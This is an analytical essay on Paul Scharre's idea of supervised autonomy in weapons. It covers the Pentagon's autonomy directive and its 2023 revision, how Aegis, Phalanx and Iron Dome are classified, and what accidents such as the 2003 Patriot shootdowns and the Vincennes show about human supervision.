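# Paul Scharre on supervised autonomy: Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome

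## What Scharre means by supervised autonomy, and why he treats it as a limited case

A supervised autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without waiting for approval, while a person monitors it and can halt it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The American Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot systems are standard examples. Paul Scharre served with a US Army sniper team in Afghanistan and later worked as a civilian policy analyst in the Pentagon. He led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in November 2012. From 2014 he ran a project on the ethics of autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

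Scharre sets out his position on these defences most fully in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), a working paper he wrote with the political scientist Michael Horowitz. They wanted to settle the terminology before anyone argued about law or morals. *Army of None* (2018), Scharre's book for general readers, draws the same line between supervised defences and weapons that nobody supervises.

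### The engagement and the person's place in it

An engagement includes searching for a target, detecting it, deciding to attack it and attacking it. Scharre and Horowitz list many smaller tasks within this process, including tracking a possible target, identifying it, pointing it out to an operator, aiming, choosing which target to attack, timing the shot and homing in. Machines have taken over several of these tasks since the Second World War, so calling a weapon "autonomous" means little without specifying which task it performs alone. For Scharre and Horowitz, the task that matters is choosing the specific target.

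A person is *in the loop* if they decide which specific target or group of targets the weapon attacks; the Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while they watch and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* if the weapon chooses and attacks targets and nobody can monitor it and intervene; such a weapon is fully autonomous.

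A person can be in the loop without ever seeing the target, even in an image. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of a fighter pilot attacking an aircraft beyond visual range. A computer reports a radar contact, and the pilot considers its altitude, its speed, its response to an electronic friend-or-foe query and the general situation before firing. Some missiles start searching for a target only after flying for a while, and the pilot may be unable to call them back. Scharre and Horowitz still place this pilot in the loop, because the pilot chose the aircraft and fired so that only that aircraft should be in the missile's field of view when its sensor switches on.

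### Why intelligence is beside the point: HARM and Harpy

Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's complexity as independent of its relationship to a human controller, though people often take "autonomous" to mean "clever". A thermostat regulates the temperature of an empty house without supervision, but it is not intelligent. A missile with far better target recognition would still be semi-autonomous if it used that ability only to hit what a person had picked.

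Their best illustration is a pair of weapons that destroy enemy radars. The American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. That is too short to search for a target, so the crew has to launch it at a particular radar or waste it. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area looking for a target and then dives into it. With a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. Its operator knows the area and the class of target but not which radar it will destroy.

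Scharre and Horowitz note that a loitering munition need not have a better sensor or algorithm than a homing missile. Harpy, a loitering munition, has no person in the loop, unlike the homing missile HARM, because it has more freedom in time and space.

Some critics reply that any homing missile already "selects" its target, since its seeker picks a signal and steers towards it. Scharre and Horowitz answer that autonomous weapons would then be about as old as the German acoustic torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres before it began listening for a ship's propeller, and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". This is a fair point about the usefulness of the critics' definition, but it does not produce a sharp boundary. Flight times can fall anywhere between four and a half minutes and 2.7 hours, and Scharre and Horowitz name no point in that range at which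 homing becomes searching. They rely on a weapon's specifications and on how crews use it, including doctrine and procedure.

By the same reasoning, old and simple air defences count as autonomous weapons. A gun that follows fixed rules about what to shoot is autonomous whenever nobody approves its targets, even if its computer is basic.

### Two definitions of supervision

The 2012 directive and the 2015 paper define supervised weapons in similar words, but with an important difference in timing. The Pentagon's definition, which Scharre and Horowitz reprint in an appendix, covers an autonomous weapon designed to let operators intervene and end engagements, even when the weapon malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Scharre and Horowitz's own definition requires that operators can monitor the weapon's performance and "intervene to halt its operation, if necessary", but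 it doesn't require that they can do so before the damage becomes unacceptable.

In rewriting the directive's terms, they also wanted to keep homing missiles out of the autonomous category and to apply "decide" only to people, to avoid disputes about machine intelligence and free will. They therefore defined an autonomous weapon as one meant to attack targets "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged".

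But elsewhere in the paper they concede that these engagements are so short that controllers may be unable to intervene before an inappropriate one occurs, although controllers can stop the system from functioning any further. The missing deadline is consistent with that concession.

Suppose a ship's defences mistake an airliner for an attacker and launch one missile, and the operator sees the error and shuts the system down before a second launch. The system meets the 2015 definition of supervised autonomy but fails the 2012 one, because the loss of an airliner is, on any ordinary reading, an unacceptable level of damage. The 2015 definition is more realistic about what a person can do in a few seconds, but for that reason it is a weaker guarantee against harm.

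### The conditions of the argument

Scharre and Horowitz do not present their case as a numbered argument, but their account of existing defensive systems contains five separate conditions:

1. The attack comes too fast for human approval. It would be physically impossible, they write, for people to take a positive decision before each engagement and still defend effectively.
2. The targets are objects (missiles, rockets or aircraft) and not people.
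3. The weapon defends a vehicle or an installation with people in it.
4. Controllers supervise in real time. They know which specific targets the weapon is attacking and can intervene.
5. The controllers are in the same place as the weapon, so they can get at the hardware. If the software fails or an enemy has hacked it, they can carry out a hardware-level override, that is, stop the weapon physically even though it no longer obeys commands.

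Only the first of these conditions gives a reason for letting the machine fire without approval. Without it, a person could stay in the loop. The second reduces the harm a mistake is likely to do, and the fourth and fifth limit how long a mistake can go on. The third looks like a moral condition, since the weapon is protecting lives, but it is also practical, because when there is a crew on board, somebody can reach the switch.

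The second condition is weaker than it sounds, because Scharre and Horowitz count aircraft as objects, and aircraft usually have people inside. They also mention a possible exception in a footnote, a South Korean sentry robot that targets people. Some sources said it had a supervised autonomous mode, while others said a person had to authorise it to fire.

The five conditions describe practice up to 2015, when Scharre and Horowitz wrote that militaries had used these systems "very narrowly to date". The paper contains no rule that future weapons must meet the same conditions, and it expressly leaves the legal, moral and policy questions for later work. Scharre and Horowitz do list features that would change the risk: whether the weapon moves, how large an area it can patrol, how cluttered the surroundings are, whether it targets people and how much destruction it can cause. A stationary border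 gun and a roaming bomber would therefore pose very different risks, even with identical targeting software.

They nonetheless judge existing supervised defences acceptable and warn against banning them by accident. They call automated defences essential to surviving in modern warfare, regard a demand for a treaty banning autonomous weapons as premature, and argue that rules covering weapons in wide use for decades "without significant concerns" almost certainly miss what is new. The phrase "without significant concerns" is generous, given that Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. The reader also has to supply the step from how militaries have used these defences to how they should use them.

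### How the Pentagon made the conditions into a rule

The Pentagon took that step in its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current version (2023) bans no type of autonomous weapon and sorts weapons by the scrutiny they need. An autonomous weapon ordinarily needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and approval at the same level again before the armed forces field it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons that attack materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In a saturation attack, so many missiles or rockets arrive together that people cannot handle each one in time. To qualify, the weapon must be defending an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board.

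Four of the five conditions are recognisable here: speed, objects, occupied places and supervision. The fifth, physical access, is missing. The 2023 exemption expressly includes "networked defense" of an installation by a weapon elsewhere, in which case the people under attack may have no switch within reach.

A separate clause goes further, exempting supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. It does not require people on board or a time-critical or saturation attack. Of the conditions in the 2015 paper, it keeps only supervision and the restriction to objects.

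For weapons exempt from senior review, the Pentagon still requires realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before development and again before fielding, officials must document that the weapon qualifies for the exemption. All autonomous weapons must complete their engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or request more operator input. This requirement applies the earlier distinction between HARM and Harpy to weapon design.

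### What changed in 2023, and whether anything changed in 2026

Officials presented the 2023 revision as minor. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own account, reported that the core of the policy was unchanged. Horowitz, by then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the revision "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). Outside the government, Lawfare, a national security law publication, also judged the new version close to the original in substance.

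This is right for most of the text. Both versions require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also objected that "will" had replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed to another gap, which lets high-level officials waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

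The 2023 revision did, however, change the rules for supervised weapons. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it added an exemption for weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles, and that this had made an armed robot dog easier to develop. Scharre and Horowitz had described defences with people beside them, but the lighter procedure now also covers machines that defend other machines.

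The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered another revision of the directive. It gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update and requires a review every year after that. Public reporting up to early December shows no new text, so the January 2023 version is the latest one known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or revised the policy without announcing it.

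The memorandum only hints at what the update might contain. It calls for AI systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Like the 2015 definition, this one sets no deadline for that action.

Analysts disagree about how much the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons need rewriting. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing categories. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants a broader definition. Its analysts argue in *Defining Autonomy* that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system.

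Congress may also write the 2023 review process into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on June 10 that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The fail-safe requirement is closer to Scharre and Horowitz's hardware-level override than anything in the 2023 exemption.

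### Heyns's objection

The arguments in all these texts depend on the supervisor being able to intervene usefully. Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, doubted this in an April 2013 report, in a passage that Scharre and Horowitz reprint. Heyns accepted that a person on the loop can in principle override the machine, but argued that this power may be limited in practice. The machine's decision processes often take nanoseconds, and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information on which the machine acted. In such cases, people are "de facto out of the loop", and the weapon is in effect fully autonomous.

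Scharre and Horowitz do not answer Heyns directly, but their paper contains a reply. The supervisor may be too late to stop the first wrong engagement but can still prevent later ones, which nobody can do with a Harpy once it is on its way. People also exercise control beforehand by writing the rules that determine which incoming objects the weapon will attack. Heyns allowed that people remain in a "wider loop" of this kind, because they program the goals and decide when to switch the weapon on.

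The reply answers the objection about speed reasonably well. Even if the operator can't stop the first shot, they can stop the rest, which matters a lot if the fault would repeat itself but much less if the first shot hits an airliner. The reply is a much weaker answer to the point about information, because the operator has to realise that the first shot was a mistake in order to stop the second. Scharre and Horowitz say that controllers are aware of the specific targets under attack, but an operator can know which radar contact the weapon is firing at without knowing that it is a friendly aircraft. If the display shows the same wrong identification that the weapon acted on, the operator has no reason to intervene. Halting the weapon is also risky in a genuine saturation attack, because shutting it down over one doubtful target leaves the ship open to every real missile behind it.

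## How Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome fit the definition

Scharre and Horowitz end their paper with an appendix that lists sixteen supervised systems. Six defend ships or sites on land: Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot, SeaRAM, the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Kashtan. The other ten are active protection systems, which are mounted on armoured vehicles and shoot at incoming rockets and missiles. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, is not in the appendix or in the list of examples in *Army of None*. Both lists are selective, so its absence does not show that Scharre would class it differently.

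### Thirty countries or eighty-nine

The 2015 paper names thirty countries that "employ or have in development" at least one such system. Elsewhere it describes the thirty as countries that "use" or "operate" them, and in his 2018 book Scharre writes that at least thirty nations "currently employ" them. The difference is small, since the appendix lists twenty-nine of the thirty as operators. The exception is South Africa, listed only as the maker of LEDS-150, a vehicle system then expected in 2015. The real number of users may well have been above thirty, because the appendix attributes Phalanx to 25 navies but names only sixteen. Israel qualifies through Patriot, Phalanx and its own vehicle defences, so adding Iron Dome would not change the count.

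*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a later survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found automatic air defences in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. The earlier figure was thirty countries, but most of the gap probably comes from what was counted. The SIPRI survey covers "automatic" and "semi-automatic" air defences together, and the oldest model still in use was the Soviet S-75 Dvina, introduced in 1957. The two figures therefore don't show growth from thirty countries to 89 in two years.

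SIPRI's narrower table of air defences "with autonomous engagement" has nineteen entries, including Phalanx, Patriot and Israel's Arrow 2, but not Aegis or Iron Dome. In the main text, however, Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Aegis has a fully automatic mode and that the mode Iron Dome uses depends on the circumstances. Their omission from the table is therefore poor evidence that either system always waits for a person to approve an engagement.

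The SIPRI survey casts doubt on whether the vehicle defences in the 2015 appendix are really supervised. Boulanin and Verbruggen examined seventeen active protection systems and concluded that all of them run the whole sequence alone, too quickly for a human to authorise *or supervise*. They cite an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile is fired from at least 400 metres away. No crew member can assess a target in 300 milliseconds. If they are right, ten of the sixteen systems in the appendix count as supervised only because the crew can switch them off afterwards.

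### Aegis: four settings and a key

Aegis connects a warship's radar to the weapons it uses against aircraft, ships and submarines. The US Navy first fielded it in 1983, and by 2018 more than eighty American warships carried it. Scharre went to see it at the Navy's training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, where the commander, Captain Pete Galluch, had a team of sailors run simulated engagements for him.

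The radar detects an object and shows it to the crew as a "track". A computer called Command and Decision then applies the active rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, to each track. The officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis begin drafting these rules months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region and the missions they expect. The captain approves the rules and is the only person who can activate them, but may delegate that power in writing to the tactical action officer on watch.

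There are four settings, which differ in who produces the firing solution (the data needed to hit the track) and who gives the final go-ahead.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does | Person's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Works out the firing solution and fires | In the loop |
| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Makes the final decision to fire | In the loop |
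| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Takes a positive action before firing | In the loop |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that fits the rules | Watches and can stop the engagement | On the loop |

Aegis is thus a semi-autonomous weapon in three of its settings and a supervised autonomous one only in Auto-Special. The captain can assign different settings to different threats, for example Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may give less warning. The ship's Aegis system is then semi-autonomous against aircraft and, at the same time, supervised autonomous against cruise missiles. This also addresses a weakness in the 2015 conditions, which count aircraft as objects, because a person still has to approve any shot at a target that may have people inside.

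The Fire Inhibit Switch can override every setting. None of the ship's weapons can fire until somebody inserts a key and turns it, changing a red light to green. While the light is red, no voltage reaches the weapons, whatever the software does, so the switch is a hardware-level override of the kind Scharre and Horowitz describe. Crews also use it to test the doctrine when a ship reaches a new region. They activate the doctrine with the weapons disabled and check whether anything in the surroundings would have set off a shot.

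At Dahlgren, a manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that by more than half. For the Auto-Special shot, the key was still at red when the simulated threat appeared. Galluch ordered it turned to green, the computer fired within what Scharre calls "a handful of heartbeats", and the tactical action officer immediately turned the key back to red. Scharre had expected to see sailors leaning back in their chairs, but he concluded that they had not surrendered their judgement to the machine.

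The demonstration is good evidence of how the Navy trains people but weaker evidence about supervised autonomy, because turning the key with one known track on the screen amounts to approving an attack on that track. The sailors were arguably still in the loop, even though the computer launched the missile. The crew would be on the loop only if the key stayed at green while new tracks kept arriving, as it would have to in a saturation attack.

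Galluch's team also showed that the crew can abort a missile after launch. After another Auto-Special shot, Galluch ordered an abort, a sailor pushed a button, and the simulated missile disappeared from the radar a few seconds later. In the earlier example of a ship that launches a missile at an airliner by mistake, an abort button would give the operator a chance of preventing even the first wrong hit, provided the crew recognised the mistake while the missile was in flight. This brings the system closer to the Pentagon's stricter 2012 definition.

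Galluch wants Auto-Special mostly because a small watch can face too many threats at once. He told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two threats. But the watch is only ten or twelve people, who may also be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats while cruise missiles come in from several directions. "You can miss things coming in," he said. He was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with no doctrine active, provided he had it tested and ready. Aegis therefore meets one condition of the definition, that people are too slow to approve each shot, only in emergencies.

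### Phalanx: about sixteen seconds

Phalanx is a close-in weapon, a radar-directed gun that protects the small area around a ship after other defences have missed. Its rules are much simpler than Aegis doctrine. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, once the radar detects an object, the computer checks whether it is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The system does not attack anything outside a set range of speeds, and the crew can adjust the limits by hand. If several objects pass the test, close-in weapons generally fire first at the most imminent threat.

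All three checks concern motion, and none establishes what the object is. Larger missile defences often send an electronic friend-or-foe query, but it can confirm only that an object is friendly. Such queries are uncommon on close-in weapons. To protect other traffic, forces generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft into their air defences and mark zones where it is safe to fire. The ship-based Phalanx can also attack fast boats, which have crews. Its land-based relative, Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles, apparently because a wrong shot is more likely to hurt bystanders on land.

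A rough calculation shows how little time there is. SIPRI gives Phalanx a tracking range of 5.5 kilometres. Suppose the attacker flies at 1,200 kilometres per hour, a speed the HARM missile can exceed. That is about 333 metres per second, and time is distance divided by speed:

5,500 m ÷ 333 m/s ≈ 16.5 seconds

This is an upper limit, because a faster missile leaves less time and the gun has to destroy the missile some way short of the ship. The manual Aegis shot in Dahlgren took at most a minute to prepare and fire. A crew that needed the full minute would have to begin when the missile was 20 kilometres away. The British Rapier missile system takes six seconds from detection to launch, and the same incoming missile would travel two kilometres in that time.

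Sixteen seconds might be enough for one person to press a button to approve a shot that the computer had already prepared. So Scharre and Horowitz's description of human approval as "physically impossible" is too strong for a single missile at this speed. The claim is much more plausible if three missiles arrive together, because one operator approving the shots in turn would have a little over five seconds for each.

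SIPRI and the 2015 appendix agree that Phalanx has a supervised mode, but it is less clear how often crews use it. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in weapons normally run with a person on the loop, because these weapons are the last line of defence, but they note that information on rules of engagement is scarce. In supervised mode, the operator makes the important decision before the attack, by switching the gun to automatic. During the attack the operator can stop the gun but, unlike an Aegis crew with a missile, cannot call back rounds already in the air.

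### Iron Dome: choosing which rockets to ignore

Iron Dome defends a larger area than a single ship, such as a city or a stretch of border, and a rocket fired towards that area may hit an apartment block or land in an empty field. Once the radar detects a rocket, the system estimates where it will land and uses that to assess whether it is worth intercepting. If it is, the next step is to launch an interceptor. People set the parameters for this assessment beforehand, as they do on Phalanx, but on Iron Dome the result can be a deliberate decision to let the rocket through.

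Iron Dome can also err by failing to fire, which Scharre's definition does not address. The power to halt the weapon helps only when the system fires at something it should have left alone. If the computer wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in a field, the operator would need to spot the mistake in time and have the power to order a launch. For the people below, that mistake could be worse than a wasted interceptor.

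Accounts differ on whether an operator approves Iron Dome's launches. Mosaic's *How Israel’s Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018) describes how the developers dealt with short-range Katyusha rockets and mortar fire from Gaza. There would be less than fifteen seconds to decide whether to fire, so the choice would be "made entirely by an automated system". Boulanin and Verbruggen write that air defences can run with a person in the loop or on it, and that for Iron Dome, as for Patriot, the mode depends on the nature and imminence of the threat and on the operational circumstances.

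The two accounts are compatible if Israeli crews use the automatic mode against the shortest-range fire and approve launches when they have more time. That is the most plausible reading, though neither source confirms it. *Mosaic* describes what the designers intended for one kind of attack, while Boulanin and Verbruggen generalise about a class of weapons. Both accounts are eight or nine years old, so neither shows how crews work in 2026.

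Under Scharre's definition, Iron Dome's classification depends on its mode. It is semi-autonomous when an operator must approve each launch, like Aegis in Auto SM, and supervised autonomous in its automatic mode, like Aegis in Auto-Special. Calling either system "autonomous" without naming the mode is therefore incomplete.

Human Rights Watch brought Iron Dome into the debate early, citing it in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Jerusalem Post took up the comparison in *Is Israel's Iron Dome the precursor to futuristic 'killer robots'?*, but calling Iron Dome a precursor implies that it is not itself a fully autonomous weapon. *Losing Humanity* has a separate category of "human-on-the-loop weapons", which is almost the same as Scharre's category of supervised autonomy, and Iron Dome's automatic mode fits it.

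The classification also affects how much wartime evidence Scharre has about supervised autonomy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that countries have had automated air defences since at least the 1980s but have not really used the automated modes widely in conflicts. That fairly describes Auto-Special as Galluch explained it, but may not hold for Iron Dome, which the Israeli military used heavily during its Gaza offensive in late 2012. If Iron Dome fired without individual approval in that campaign and later ones, there is far more wartime experience of supervised autonomy than Scharre's remark implies. If operators approved most launches, he is right, and Iron Dome's record provides little evidence about automatic firing.

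### Defending a town from a distance

Iron Dome fits one of the 2015 conditions better than the two naval systems do, because the rockets and mortar rounds it was built to stop have nobody on board, whereas Aegis can fire at aircraft and Phalanx at boats. It fits two other conditions less well.

Scharre and Horowitz describe defences of vehicles and installations with people in them. A town is not ordinarily called either, but they write that automated missile defences can also play "an invaluable role in defending civilian populations from attack". The moral reason for requiring people to be inside what is defended is at least as strong for civilians as for sailors. The practical reason is weaker, because a ship's crew can stop the weapon that defends them, while a town's residents have no control over Iron Dome and may not know which mode it is in.

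In *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, legal scholars Richemond Barak and Feinberg (2016) ask whether Iron Dome should count as a weapon at all, and whether such defences could belong to civil defence under the laws of war. Scharre uses "weapon" for the whole combination of a sensor, something that decides whether to attack, and a munition. Iron Dome has all three, so it is a weapon by his definition.

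Distance is the more serious difference. An Aegis crew has the Fire Inhibit Switch on board, a few steps from the consoles. A system that covers a city or a border can have its launchers far from its operators, and spreading the launchers out is a natural way to cover more ground. As long as the software and the communications link work, an operator several kilometres away can stop further launches as quickly as one standing beside the launcher. The fifth condition concerns what happens if either fails, when somebody has to disable the launcher by hand. In an attack that allows less than fifteen seconds for each decision, a person who had to drive there for even a few minutes would arrive too late to stop many launches.

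## What accidents show about human supervision

Heyns doubted that a supervisor would know enough to step in at the right moment. Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq bear on that doubt. American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Scharre reconstructs both accidents in *Army of None*. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who led the Army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant afterwards, explains them in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

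Like Aegis, Patriot can run with a person in the loop (manual mode) or on it (automatic mode), and crews can set the mode separately for different threats. In either mode, they can abort a missile in flight.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

A 22-year-old second lieutenant and two enlisted soldiers made up the crew that shot down the Tornado. Their equipment was older than the model they had trained on and could not exchange data with the rest of their battalion, so they had only a radio and their own screen. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, because the plane was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The screen showed it heading for the battery.

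A friend-or-foe signal should have exposed the mistake. The Tornado's signal was not working, and the Patriot could not have read it anyway because nobody had loaded the codes. The lieutenant asked other units by radio whether they saw the missile. None did, but their radars may not have been in a position to detect it. With seconds to decide, the crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and Dave Williams. Scharre places these operators in the loop, so the shootdown was not a failure of supervised autonomy in his strict sense.

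The Army then ordered crews to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could track a target but not fire until somebody made the launchers ready. Units could stay in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to respond.

On 2 April a Patriot unit on the road to Baghdad detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. The false track probably came from interference between Patriot radars, which the Army had strung out along the highway instead of spreading over an area. The battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But its batteries were in automatic mode, and two missiles launched at once. Hawley writes that the director either did not know or did not remember that this would happen. The missiles' seekers found no ballistic missile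 and locked on to a nearby F/A-18, which was broadcasting its friend-or-foe signal and appeared on Patriot's radar as an aircraft. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the missiles coming and tried to evade them, but they killed him.

The order had the same effect as turning the Aegis key at Dahlgren with Auto-Special active and a track on the screen. The sailors at Dahlgren knew that turning the key would launch a missile. The Army had added its second step so that commanders would check the target again, but the step serves that purpose only if the person taking it knows it is the last one before launch.

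Scharre writes that nobody was found at fault in either case, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. The board believed there was enough evidence at the time to abort, which Hawley calls hindsight bias. The board's view implies that a supervisor had the means and the information to save White and did not use them, whereas Hawley's implies that the power to abort was of little use that night because nobody had a reason to use it.

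### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Army investigators found that Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". Army researchers identified automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports or recommends without enough checking. Scharre agrees that the operators failed to question the machine when they should have. That is hard to reconcile with his account of the Tornado, in which the lieutenant did ask other units and had no information suggesting that the aircraft was friendly.

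She had no reason for doubt, though the Army could have given her one. Testers had already seen Patriot misidentify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had not fixed the fault or covered it in operator training. Her battery also had good reason for confidence, because it had shot down a real ballistic missile the night before. It shot down another the night after and ended the campaign with 45 per cent of all successful ballistic missile engagements.

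Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces its problems to the origin of its automatic mode. Engineers adapted the logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where objects are much easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and apparent success made the Army complacent. Hawley set out the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. Twelve years later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

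The general who asked for Hawley's help described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert while nothing happens, and a long run of correct results discourages them from checking. They also lose practice at the task the machine has taken over, and they lose the awareness of the surrounding airspace that they need to judge a doubtful track. They therefore notice faults late and take longer to regain control. Making the machine more reliable does not solve this, and may make it worse by giving operators fewer errors to learn from.

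Hawley therefore argues that automation often calls for more training. He says crews should learn from experience when to trust the system. They need to practice on hard, ambiguous cases instead of rote drills, and to have enough time in the job to become expert. He also wants developers to test designs with skilled operators early enough to change the designs. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and was teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened training substantially, it still moved people on before they were proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

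Hawley argues that without such training, the operator's presence changes little and the result is "a de facto fully automated system". He is no longer sure what adequate training would be, and he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still supports automatic fire against a saturation attack, and he warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also fail.

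Tighter control also weakened missile defence in 2003. After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after that.

### What Scharre thinks Aegis crews do better

Scharre contrasts this record with the Aegis crews, who write and test their own automatic rules. Patriot operators in 2003 chose from a few modes whose rules other people had written years before. Captain Galluch was also more experienced than the lieutenant in Kuwait, who was fresh out of training. Galluch had served for eighteen years, including on three Aegis ships, before he took command of one.

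Hawley told Scharre that practice also matters. Aegis crews use their system every day at sea and find out how well they are doing. Patriot crews in peacetime mostly watch their screens, and they train in what Hawley called a "sham environment". The Army judges their commanders by how many trained crews they keep ready, which gives the commanders a reason not to make the training too demanding.

The comparison reflects a wider dispute about accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that they are inevitable, or "normal", in systems whose many parts interact in unforeseen ways and leave little time to correct a fault. Other researchers point to "high-reliability organisations", which keep accidents rare through constant practice and attention to small failures. Scharre's best example is the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between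 1915 and 1963, when the programme began, and by 2003 it had lost none that were certified under the programme.

Scharre thinks Aegis crews have achieved something similar, and notes that nearly thirty years had passed without another disaster like the *Vincennes*. This evidence is weaker than the submarine record, because submarines risk sinking whenever they are at sea, while an Aegis ship risks shooting down the wrong aircraft mainly when it expects a fight. Galluch had spent months in the Gulf with no automatic rules active. During the opening phase of the Iraq war, by contrast, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while more than sixty Patriot units were deployed. Aegis crews may have had fewer accidents partly because they were less often in situations where one could happen.

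### The Vincennes and the limits of human judgement

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz. According to Scharre, Iran Air Flight 655 and an Iranian F-14 fighter took off in close succession from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic, and the crew confused their radar tracks. The airliner was on its normal route and broadcasting its identification signal, but it did not answer the ship's warnings. The captain believed that an F-14 was attacking and ordered the crew to fire, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

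The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while sailors told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. This was close to the opposite of automation bias, since the crew would have done better to rely on the system's data. It also counts against the assumption that a weapon is safer whenever a person makes the final decision.

Scharre argues that Aegis, following well-written rules, should not have fired at an aircraft on a commercial route with a working identification signal. That is plausible, but it depends on the computer receiving the signal correctly and on the officers who write the rules, who might build their own false expectations into them.

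In a Phalanx accident, by contrast, the machine made the error. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, to decoy an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, set to acquire targets automatically, locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the *Missouri* without injuring anyone, according to the Pentagon's later report on depleted uranium in that war. The *Jarrett*'s crew would have had to prevent this before the burst, by keeping the gun from firing while a friendly ship lay beyond the chaff.

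### The Gettysburg, 2024

The Aegis record that Scharre praised in 2018 ended on the night of 21–22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

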